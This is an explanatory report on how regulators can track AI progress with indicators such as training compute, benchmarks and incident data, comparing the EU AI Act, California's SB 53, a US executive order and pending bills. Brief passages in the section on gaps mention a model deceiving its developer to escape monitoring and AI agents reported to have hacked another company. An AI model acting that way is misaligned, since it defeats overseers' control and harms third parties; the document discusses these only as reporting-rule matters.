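# Monitoring AI progress to keep regulation current: which indicators regulators can use

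## Why AI rules go out of date and what an indicator does

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) take years to write and amend, while developers release new models every few months. When a technology changes faster than the law that governs it, the law ends up describing an earlier version of the technology. Legal scholars call this gap the pacing problem. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, illustrated the speed with the time services took to reach 100 million users: four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half years for Instagram, and two months for the chatbot ChatGPT.

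Tracking indicators is one way to keep AI rules current. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly in the same way, so that a change in it is evidence about AI or its effects. A regulator who watches the right indicators can learn that a rule no longer fits before the failure becomes obvious.

### How the EU's AI Act aged before it applied

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It assumed that each system has an intended purpose, such as grading students or assisting the police, and that officials can judge how dangerous the system is from that purpose. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model behind it could write a poem, suggest a diagnosis or produce software, so it belonged in several risk classes at once. The draft did not define general-purpose AI, as Verfassungsblog pointed out. Lawmakers could rework the Act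 freely only because it was still a draft. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU published the finished law on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

The new chapter introduced its own presumption, that a model belongs in the most strictly regulated class if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. That rule applied from 2 August 2025. Some months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had become famous for a strong model that it said it had built at a fraction of the usual cost. In the law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, from spring 2025, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold already, and that DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier abilities with less computation.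 The first development is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. A year later the threshold had not changed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

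Broader wording would not have helped much. The 2021 draft already defined its categories by use rather than technique, so that they would still apply when techniques changed. Officials can interpret a general term to cover a new case, but however broadly they read "intended purpose", they cannot use it to classify a model that has no particular purpose.

The alternative is adaptive regulation, meaning rules written from the start with a plan for revising them as evidence comes in. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for emerging technologies, because lawmakers know little at the outset and the technology keeps changing. But companies need to know which rules they will face next year, and a regulator free to change rules at will could do so arbitrarily. Timing is also difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),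 written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof leave people exposed in the meantime. Indicators do not resolve this dilemma, but they let lawmakers decide in advance how much evidence is enough, before anyone knows whom that decision will hurt.

### How developers make a frontier model

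A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws differ on which models qualify. The model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer.

Developers start with pretraining, in which they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text or code outside its training data, so lower is better.

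The next stage, post-training, draws out the base model's existing abilities and adds new ones. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which makes the reward easy to supply.

The model also uses computation each time someone runs it, a process called inference. Reasoning systems use far more computation for inference than earlier chatbots did because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

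Progress can come from any of these stages, so a regulator who measures only one can miss a year's progress in the others. For most of the past decade, progress came from bigger training runs. During 2025, according to the same report, it came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, concludes that a model below a legal limit on training computation may perform like one above it if its users use enough computation for inference.

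The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The similar term FLOPS often means operations per second, whereas the EU's limit is a total. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while 10,000 such chips at full speed would need under twelve days.

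Abilities need a different kind of measurement. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside testers give the same tasks to different models and compare the scores. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. By late 2025, the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Those scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish the best models from one another, a problem called saturation.

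### From a reading to a revised rule

Four steps connect a measurement to a changed rule: measure, compare, review and revise. The comparison involves two kinds of number that are often confused. A threshold is the value at which a company takes on a legal duty or its model enters a regulated class. A trigger is a value or pattern of readings that obliges the regulator to review or change the rule.

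Suppose lawmakers had wanted the 10<sup>25</sup> limit to single out roughly the ten most capable models in the world. They could have required a review once more than twenty models had passed the limit, or once any model below it scored as well on an agreed test as the typical model above it. Officials would then check whether the rule still caught the models lawmakers meant it to catch, and would move the threshold, choose another indicator, or leave the rule alone and publish their reasons. Either of Regnier's two developments could have triggered a review on a known date.

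The EU's arrangement is looser. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, as Pinsent Masons explains, but no agreed indicator value triggers a revision, and the Commission itself decides when one is needed.

Regulators also need to revise their choice of indicators, because most indicators are proxies that measure something easy to measure in place of what matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives pretraining compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, and argues that any legal definition of frontier AI needs to allow for change. Proxies can also affect how companies behave, since a developer that knows the threshold can train a model to fall just below it.

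### Five kinds of indicator

Regulators can measure AI at several points between the purchase of the chips and the injury to a person.

| Kind | Examples | Before or after the harm? | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, chips, training data, spending | Before, often before the model exists | Developers, cloud and chip companies; outsiders estimate |
| Abilities | Benchmark scores, tests for dangerous abilities, pretraining loss | Before, if testing precedes use | Developers for unreleased models; anyone with access for released ones |
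| Development process | AI's share of research work, safety tests before release | Before, sometimes by a long way | Developers, almost alone |
| Deployment | Users, revenue, adoption by sector | Usually before, as exposure grows; partly alongside | Developers and their business customers; statistics offices through surveys |
| Harm | Accidents, fraud, misuse, discrimination | After | Victims, companies, sector regulators, journalists |

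Indicators that give earlier warning usually give weaker evidence. A huge chip order may precede any harm by a year or more, but most such orders lead to no harm, so a regulator who acted on chip orders alone would often act unnecessarily. An accident report is much stronger evidence, but it comes after the harm has happened. Early indicators therefore suit light measures, such as a closer look at one developer, while heavier measures need support from indicators further down the table.

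Limited access makes this worse, since the earliest readings are mostly private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how developers build and test their most advanced models, especially those they use only inside the company. Data for the harm row, by contrast, are spread across thousands of people and institutions, and nobody sees all of them.

### Where the idea of government monitoring came from

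The proposal that governments should track AI continuously predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic noted that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mainly by calling experts together after something had happened. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to track changes.

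Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems and found that their accuracy varied by gender and skin type; IBM improved its system in response. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found large disparities between demographic groups. Both studies tested systems at a single point in time, but companies update such systems all the time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously on products already on the market.

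They also wanted governments to track abilities that were still being researched. Officials could count research papers by subfield, or compare systems' scores on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with their scores on deliberately harder versions of it. If the ImageNet scores rose much faster, accuracy was improving faster than reliability. Published research had also linked the abilities of language models to the amount of computation used to train them, so officials could monitor where large amounts of computing power were in use and learn early who was likely to release a powerful system.

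They predicted that without such monitoring, deployments would take policymakers by surprise and lead to hurried lawmaking. The late rewriting of the AI Act fits that prediction fairly well, though it cannot show that better statistics would have changed the 2021 draft. They also said the most likely way for their own plan to fail was that a government would set up a measurement office whose output never reached the people who make decisions. They therefore advised starting with small pilot projects, each addressing a definite question for a named group of officials.

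In their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark assumed that the AI field would publish most of what mattered, and said governments would need no more access to companies' information than an ordinary customer has. The assumption about publication soon went out of date. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 but withheld its size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Keeping an eye on AI* in July 2023 with support from a UK government department. The report reviewed existing efforts to monitor AI and found them useful but fragile. Stanford University's AI Index came out once a year, too infrequently to keep up with the field. The research group Epoch had catalogued more than 500 models, but it depended on what developers chose to publish and on its own estimates for the rest, so it missed unreleased models.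 The AI Incident Database relied on news stories and volunteers, which favours spectacular failures over small, pervasive ones. Benchmarks were little more reliable, because a high score may mean only that the test questions were in the training data.

Governments could fill some of these gaps because they can compel disclosure and keep commercial secrets. The institute suggested that developers submit standard reports on compute and training data, with help from the cloud companies that rent out the chips. It left much of the data collection to sector regulators because they know their fields better than a central office does. A medicines agency, for example, better understands a diagnostic tool. For general-purpose models, it proposed a central body in direct contact with developers, so that several regulators wouldn't each question the same company about the same model.

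It also listed three pilots that the UK could start immediately: a public national repository of harms and failures, regular figures on computing use for training and inference, and advance notice to the government of large training runs. The institute backed the compute figures but warned that more efficient or more specialised models could make them a poorer guide to ability.

### Which of these proposals exist today

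The EU has come closest to the third pilot. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose models, within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that a model meets it. The AI Office also does much of what the institute wanted from a central body. A panel of independent scientists can send the office "qualified alerts" about risks from these models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). These alerts are a version of the early-warning system Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

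The harm repository exists only in part. Developers of models in the strictest EU class must record serious incidents and report them to regulators, but this duty does not create a register that the public can search.

International comparison has advanced further. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an index that compares countries' AI policies, research, infrastructure and other results; *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes it as still evolving. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now assesses foreign models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites its work among the assessments that placed the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones by mid-2026.

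The pilot on computing use has the weakest legal basis. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that they all attach duties to training rather than to inference, the computation done when a model is used. A government that wants figures on inference must therefore rely on other legal powers, estimates, or what companies volunteer.

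## What regulators may change and what they may see

Before choosing an indicator, a regulator has to find out which rule it could change, who has the authority to change that rule, and what data it already receives by law. As of December 2026, the answers differ considerably by jurisdiction. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. California's officials have a deadline of 1 January 2027 but can only make recommendations. At the US federal level, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can set a threshold without legislative approval, but companies don't have to comply with the order that grants this power.

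### The EU's fixed number for a moving class

The AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard therefore rises automatically as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model meets the standard if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but this threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

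Officials may consider more than the figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, they judge capabilities with appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but the Act does not name any benchmark or set a score for one.

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act (full text at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission must amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators when the state of the art makes this necessary, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

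Amending the Act itself is harder. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes six months of fast-paced negotiations over the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026. The package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because the technical standards weren't ready. It kept the scrutiny of the most powerful models in place.

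The Commission had not used its power to change the threshold by April 2026, when Bertuzzi reported that it had made no commitment to do so, and its online text of Article 51 still gives 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that the threshold should keep singling out the most advanced models. At the time, a handful of companies made such models, and a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. Regulators can use those two facts as a baseline. If dozens of companies now pass the threshold, or if passing it costs a tenth as much, it no longer singles out the most advanced models.

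The Commission can also act on a single model without touching the threshold. It may designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and it can update those criteria by delegated act. As published in 2024, the annex covers:

- the model's size, measured in parameters, and its training data;
- its training compute, or a substitute such as cost, training time or energy use;
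- the kinds of input and output it handles;
- its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model, and its number of registered end users.

This set of indicators is much wider than the compute figure. But the 10,000 businesses is the only value given, and the indicators aren't weighted, so a developer below the compute threshold can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

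A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", in the wording that Pinsent Masons quotes. Designation and rebuttal both correct misclassifications one model at a time, which works while there are few of them. If tens of models exceed the threshold, as Bertuzzi expected, the AI Office could face tens of separate arguments about models that a higher threshold would have excluded.

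Under Article 90, the scientific panel may send a qualified alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic-risk model. The public should be able to see a designation, because the Commission must publish a list of the models in the class. The Act does not require it to publish alerts, so outsiders may never learn that one was sent.

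Under Article 112, as published in 2024, the Commission reviews the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year, but its first full report on the Act is not due until August 2029, and later ones follow every four years. The Act sets no date for reviewing the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

The threshold determines much of the data the AI Office receives. The notice that developers must send within two weeks can come early because they plan training and allocate compute in advance, a point Pinsent Masons draws from the Act's preamble. Developers in the class must also evaluate their models and report serious incidents. But a developer whose model stays below 10<sup>25</sup> sends no notice, so the AI Office receives the least information about the models that would show the threshold to be too high.

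### California's yearly recommendation

California followed the EU in using a compute threshold and added a timetable for reconsidering it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the first training run. A developer that uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pretraining and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

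A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run. It becomes a large frontier developer, and takes on most of the law's duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, even if they train a very dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that additional legislation may then be necessary.

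Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must weigh whether companies can tell, if possible before they begin training, if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether somebody other than the developer can verify the answer. The department must also consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and follow any definition in federal law or regulation to the extent that it suits the purposes of SB 53.

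These criteria favour compute and revenue over tests of ability. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but it learns a model's benchmark scores only after the model exists. Compute does less well on verification because developers don't have to report it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to include training compute. The department must therefore advise on a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold without getting the figures under this law that would show which models are near it.

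The department also can't change anything itself, because SB 53 leaves the decision with the legislature. The California State Assembly analysed amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, so a recommendation from the department this winter would normally change the rule about a year later. That is a long wait by the standards of AI development, but much shorter than the EU's four-year reviews.

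The part of SB 53 that can change fastest is the part companies write themselves. Each large developer must publish a framework that sets out its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them, and what would cause it to update the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Officials can compare the published frameworks to see where each company sets its thresholds. A company may relax a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons, but relaxing one secretly would break the law.

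*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), an implementation guide for such laws, presents this as deliberate. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then check their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later laws. On this view, the first definitions matter less than whether the state can learn enough to write better ones.

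New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law in scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both apply a revenue test only when deciding who counts as a large developer. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

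### A classified threshold in Washington

The federal government had no comparable statute in December 2026. It had come close to adopting a stricter system that spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities at a pace that alarmed national security officials. Jordamøn reported in May that the White House was considering mandatory testing before release, which Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared to the approval of new drugs.

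Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, was much lighter. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Developers may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a licensing requirement.

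Unlike the EU's and California's thresholds, the order's threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on how much computation went into it, so a more efficient training method doesn't make it obsolete. The order also doesn't require a waiting period or legislative vote before officials change the threshold. But it covers only one field, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone build a biological weapon.

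The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, identified several ways voluntary review could miss risks: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short. It also noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new funding. Federal power extends beyond voluntary review, however. According to the same briefing, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

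### Should the criteria be secret?

The order left open how to decide which systems are covered, a question the think tank IAPS singled out as consequential. The deadline for answering it was 1 August. In a letter to the president on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories were still asking the administration to publish the framework.

There are good reasons to keep some test material secret. Tasks that measure hacking ability well can also teach hacking, and the best may rely on vulnerabilities that the government knows about but nobody has fixed. Secrecy also keeps questions out of training data, where all public benchmarks soon end up.

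Developers can't plan for a secret threshold, although they can ask about a particular model, and the order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Outsiders are worse off. If the NSA designated two models in 2026 and ten in 2027, the public could not tell whether AI had become more dangerous or the agency had lowered its threshold, so the count would be useless as an indicator of progress. California couldn't adopt the test either, since SB 53 favours definitions that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. Secrecy also raises a fairness problem. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes this problem in a different proposal, for licensed private assessors, using the example of an engineer whose bridge design fails inspection and who never learns why.

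Most of the disagreement goes away if the government separates the test questions from the rules of the test. The reasons for keeping the questions classified don't apply to the rules, so it could still publish which abilities it measures, what threshold it uses, when it last changed that threshold, and how many models it has tested and designated. Schools do the same when they publish a syllabus and pass mark but keep the exam paper secret. Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's scoring, and only an independent reviewer with a security clearance could remove that doubt.

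### What companies have promised the federal government

Two sets of voluntary arrangements add to the order. The first is a set of testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, Jordamøn reports, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Federal officials can therefore examine some models before release, but this access depends on the developers' goodwill because no federal statute guarantees it. The Congressional Research Service observed that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, and Congress had never formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

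The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding.

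According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed, in early December, on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for setting up the internal team and hiring the auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day the companies aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

The accord may produce many measurements that nobody can compare, which limits its use for tracking AI progress. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories chose no common auditor or testing method and have only agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. The auditors report to the company's own board committee, and neither Business Standard nor Infosecurity Magazine describes any duty to send the reports to the government. A separate group of senior officials, the Super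 Intelligence Force, may do more to inform policy. The president announced it on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says it will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed to replace this patchwork with a federal regulator. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill's obligations as depending on what a system can do, but the tiers in the version introduced in July also depend heavily on the developer's revenue and spending. Amuse on X explains that large developers would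 publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits, while only very large ones would need continuous assessment by licensed outside organisations. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

Spending is easy to audit and hard to hide, but it has the same weakness as compute. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls, a developer can reach it while spending too little to enter the top tier. The bill partly makes up for this with an emergency power. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", a phrase quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary would still need some kind of measurement to justify using that power.

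*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, the regulator would need an agreed measure of capability growth. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

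A planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to the summary that WLRN quotes. The indicator for this is missing, so the ban can't be enforced until somebody decides which tests a system has to pass to meet that description and which humans to compare it with.

An earlier, less noticed proposal came closer to creating a national monitoring office. In the June draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act later grew, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed giving CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop reported that CAISI's tasks would have included evaluating AI systems and monitoring AI progress. Federal statistical agencies would also have added questions on AI use to their surveys. The sponsors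 then split most of the draft into eleven bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July. Saxena found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### What stays out of sight

The largest gap concerns models that a company uses internally but has not released. A developer can use its best model for its own research for months before releasing it, and most legal duties begin only at release. The preamble to the EU's Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, but also states that the duties for models with systemic risk should always apply. Lawyers can argue over which statement governs a very capable model that stays inside the company. The notification duty helps, since the compute figure triggers it, but the AI Office learns from a notice only that the model exists and little about what it is doing.

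SB 53 goes further on this point than the other laws in force. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. But the law gives the office no power to test the models, and the office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other agencies and the legislature, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The Department of Technology, which is responsible for saying where the frontier is, may therefore never see these summaries, even though they are the state's best information about it.

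Near misses are another gap. Under SB 53, the theft or leak of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. WLRN reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. On a plain reading of SB 53, a similar break-in that injured nobody and caused less than a billion dollars of damage would probably not be reportable unless the deception clause applied. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June federal draft would not have required actual harm. A regulator who wants early warning needs that wider definition, because a report that is required only after people have been hurt comes too late. Singer and colleagues similarly conclude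 that California still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

Several proposals would send inspectors into AI companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for independent monitors within the companies to evaluate and report risks. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate for both internal use and released products. Until such a law passes, officials depend on employees who are willing to speak up. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised yearly figures on those reports.

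### The rules side by side

| Rule, December 2026 | Adjustable part | Who adjusts it | Speed | Data the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute presumption | The 10<sup>25</sup> figure; added benchmarks and indicators | Commission, by delegated act; Parliament or Council can object | Drafting time, then usually three to six months; no fixed review date | Notice within two weeks; serious incident reports |
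| EU AI Act, single designation | Whether one model is in the systemic-risk class | Commission, on its own initiative or after a panel alert | No fixed period | Panel alerts; information the Commission demands from the developer |
| California SB 53 | Definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation | About a year from recommendation to new rule | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days; published frameworks; no compute figures |
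| New York RAISE Act | Scope, including the revenue test for large developers | Legislature can amend the law | As long as a new law takes | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber threshold for a "covered frontier model" | NSA director, after consulting other officials | No prescribed waiting period | Up to 30 days' access to a model, if the developer agrees |
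| White House Accord | Shared standards for controls and audits | The signatory companies | Regular meetings; first standards due 31 January 2027 | No reporting duty described; auditors report to company boards |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Revenue and spending tiers | Congress would set them | Not in force | Incident reports; published frameworks |

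## Training compute as an indicator

The EU and California had good reasons for basing their thresholds on training compute. It is known in advance, and it is hard to hide from suppliers and utilities because a large training run needs a building full of scarce chips and as much electricity as a town. Until about 2024, the models trained with the most compute were also usually the most capable.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains the link between compute and ability through scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as developers add data and computation. Officials can use these laws to estimate roughly how big an advance to expect from a given increase in either. A compute threshold also placed the burden of regulation on a few rich companies rather than ordinary users. Caputo warned in January 2025 that all of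 this depended on bigger pretraining runs remaining the main source of progress. By December 2026, the link between compute and ability had weakened so much that most of Anthropic's new models fell below California's threshold.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Most developers keep the figure secret, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate it:

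C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the compute of the pretraining run in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations.

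Pretraining a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about what Caputo gives for leading models at the start of 2025, takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the AI Office, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California law.

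Many large models contain dozens of sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. If a developer advertises two trillion parameters but the model uses only 400 billion per token, an official who puts the advertised number into the formula will overestimate training compute fivefold.

An official who knows what hardware was used can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the developer achieves. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit number format long used for training. At 40% of that peak, 32,000 H100s perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, which is California's threshold. The same chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format will be off by about a factor of two,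 even if the other figures are right.

### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding better training methods, data and network designs, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer that wants to match the 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model one year later needs 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. After two years it needs only 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which puts the new model below both thresholds even though it can do everything the old one could.

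How soon this happens depends heavily on the rate:

| Fall in required compute | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it drops below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 22 months |
| Threefold a year | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 14 months |
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7 months |

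The current rate of improvement in compute efficiency is uncertain. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that pretraining methods new in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Commenting in a personal capacity, the staff member called gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

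*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. Suppose compute accounts for all of the rest and doubles in a year, and progress is measured in doublings. A 60% share would then mean that better algorithms made training 2.8 times as efficient that year, while an 80% share would mean 16 times. A regulator who used this estimate to adjust a threshold could be wrong by a factor of almost six within a year.

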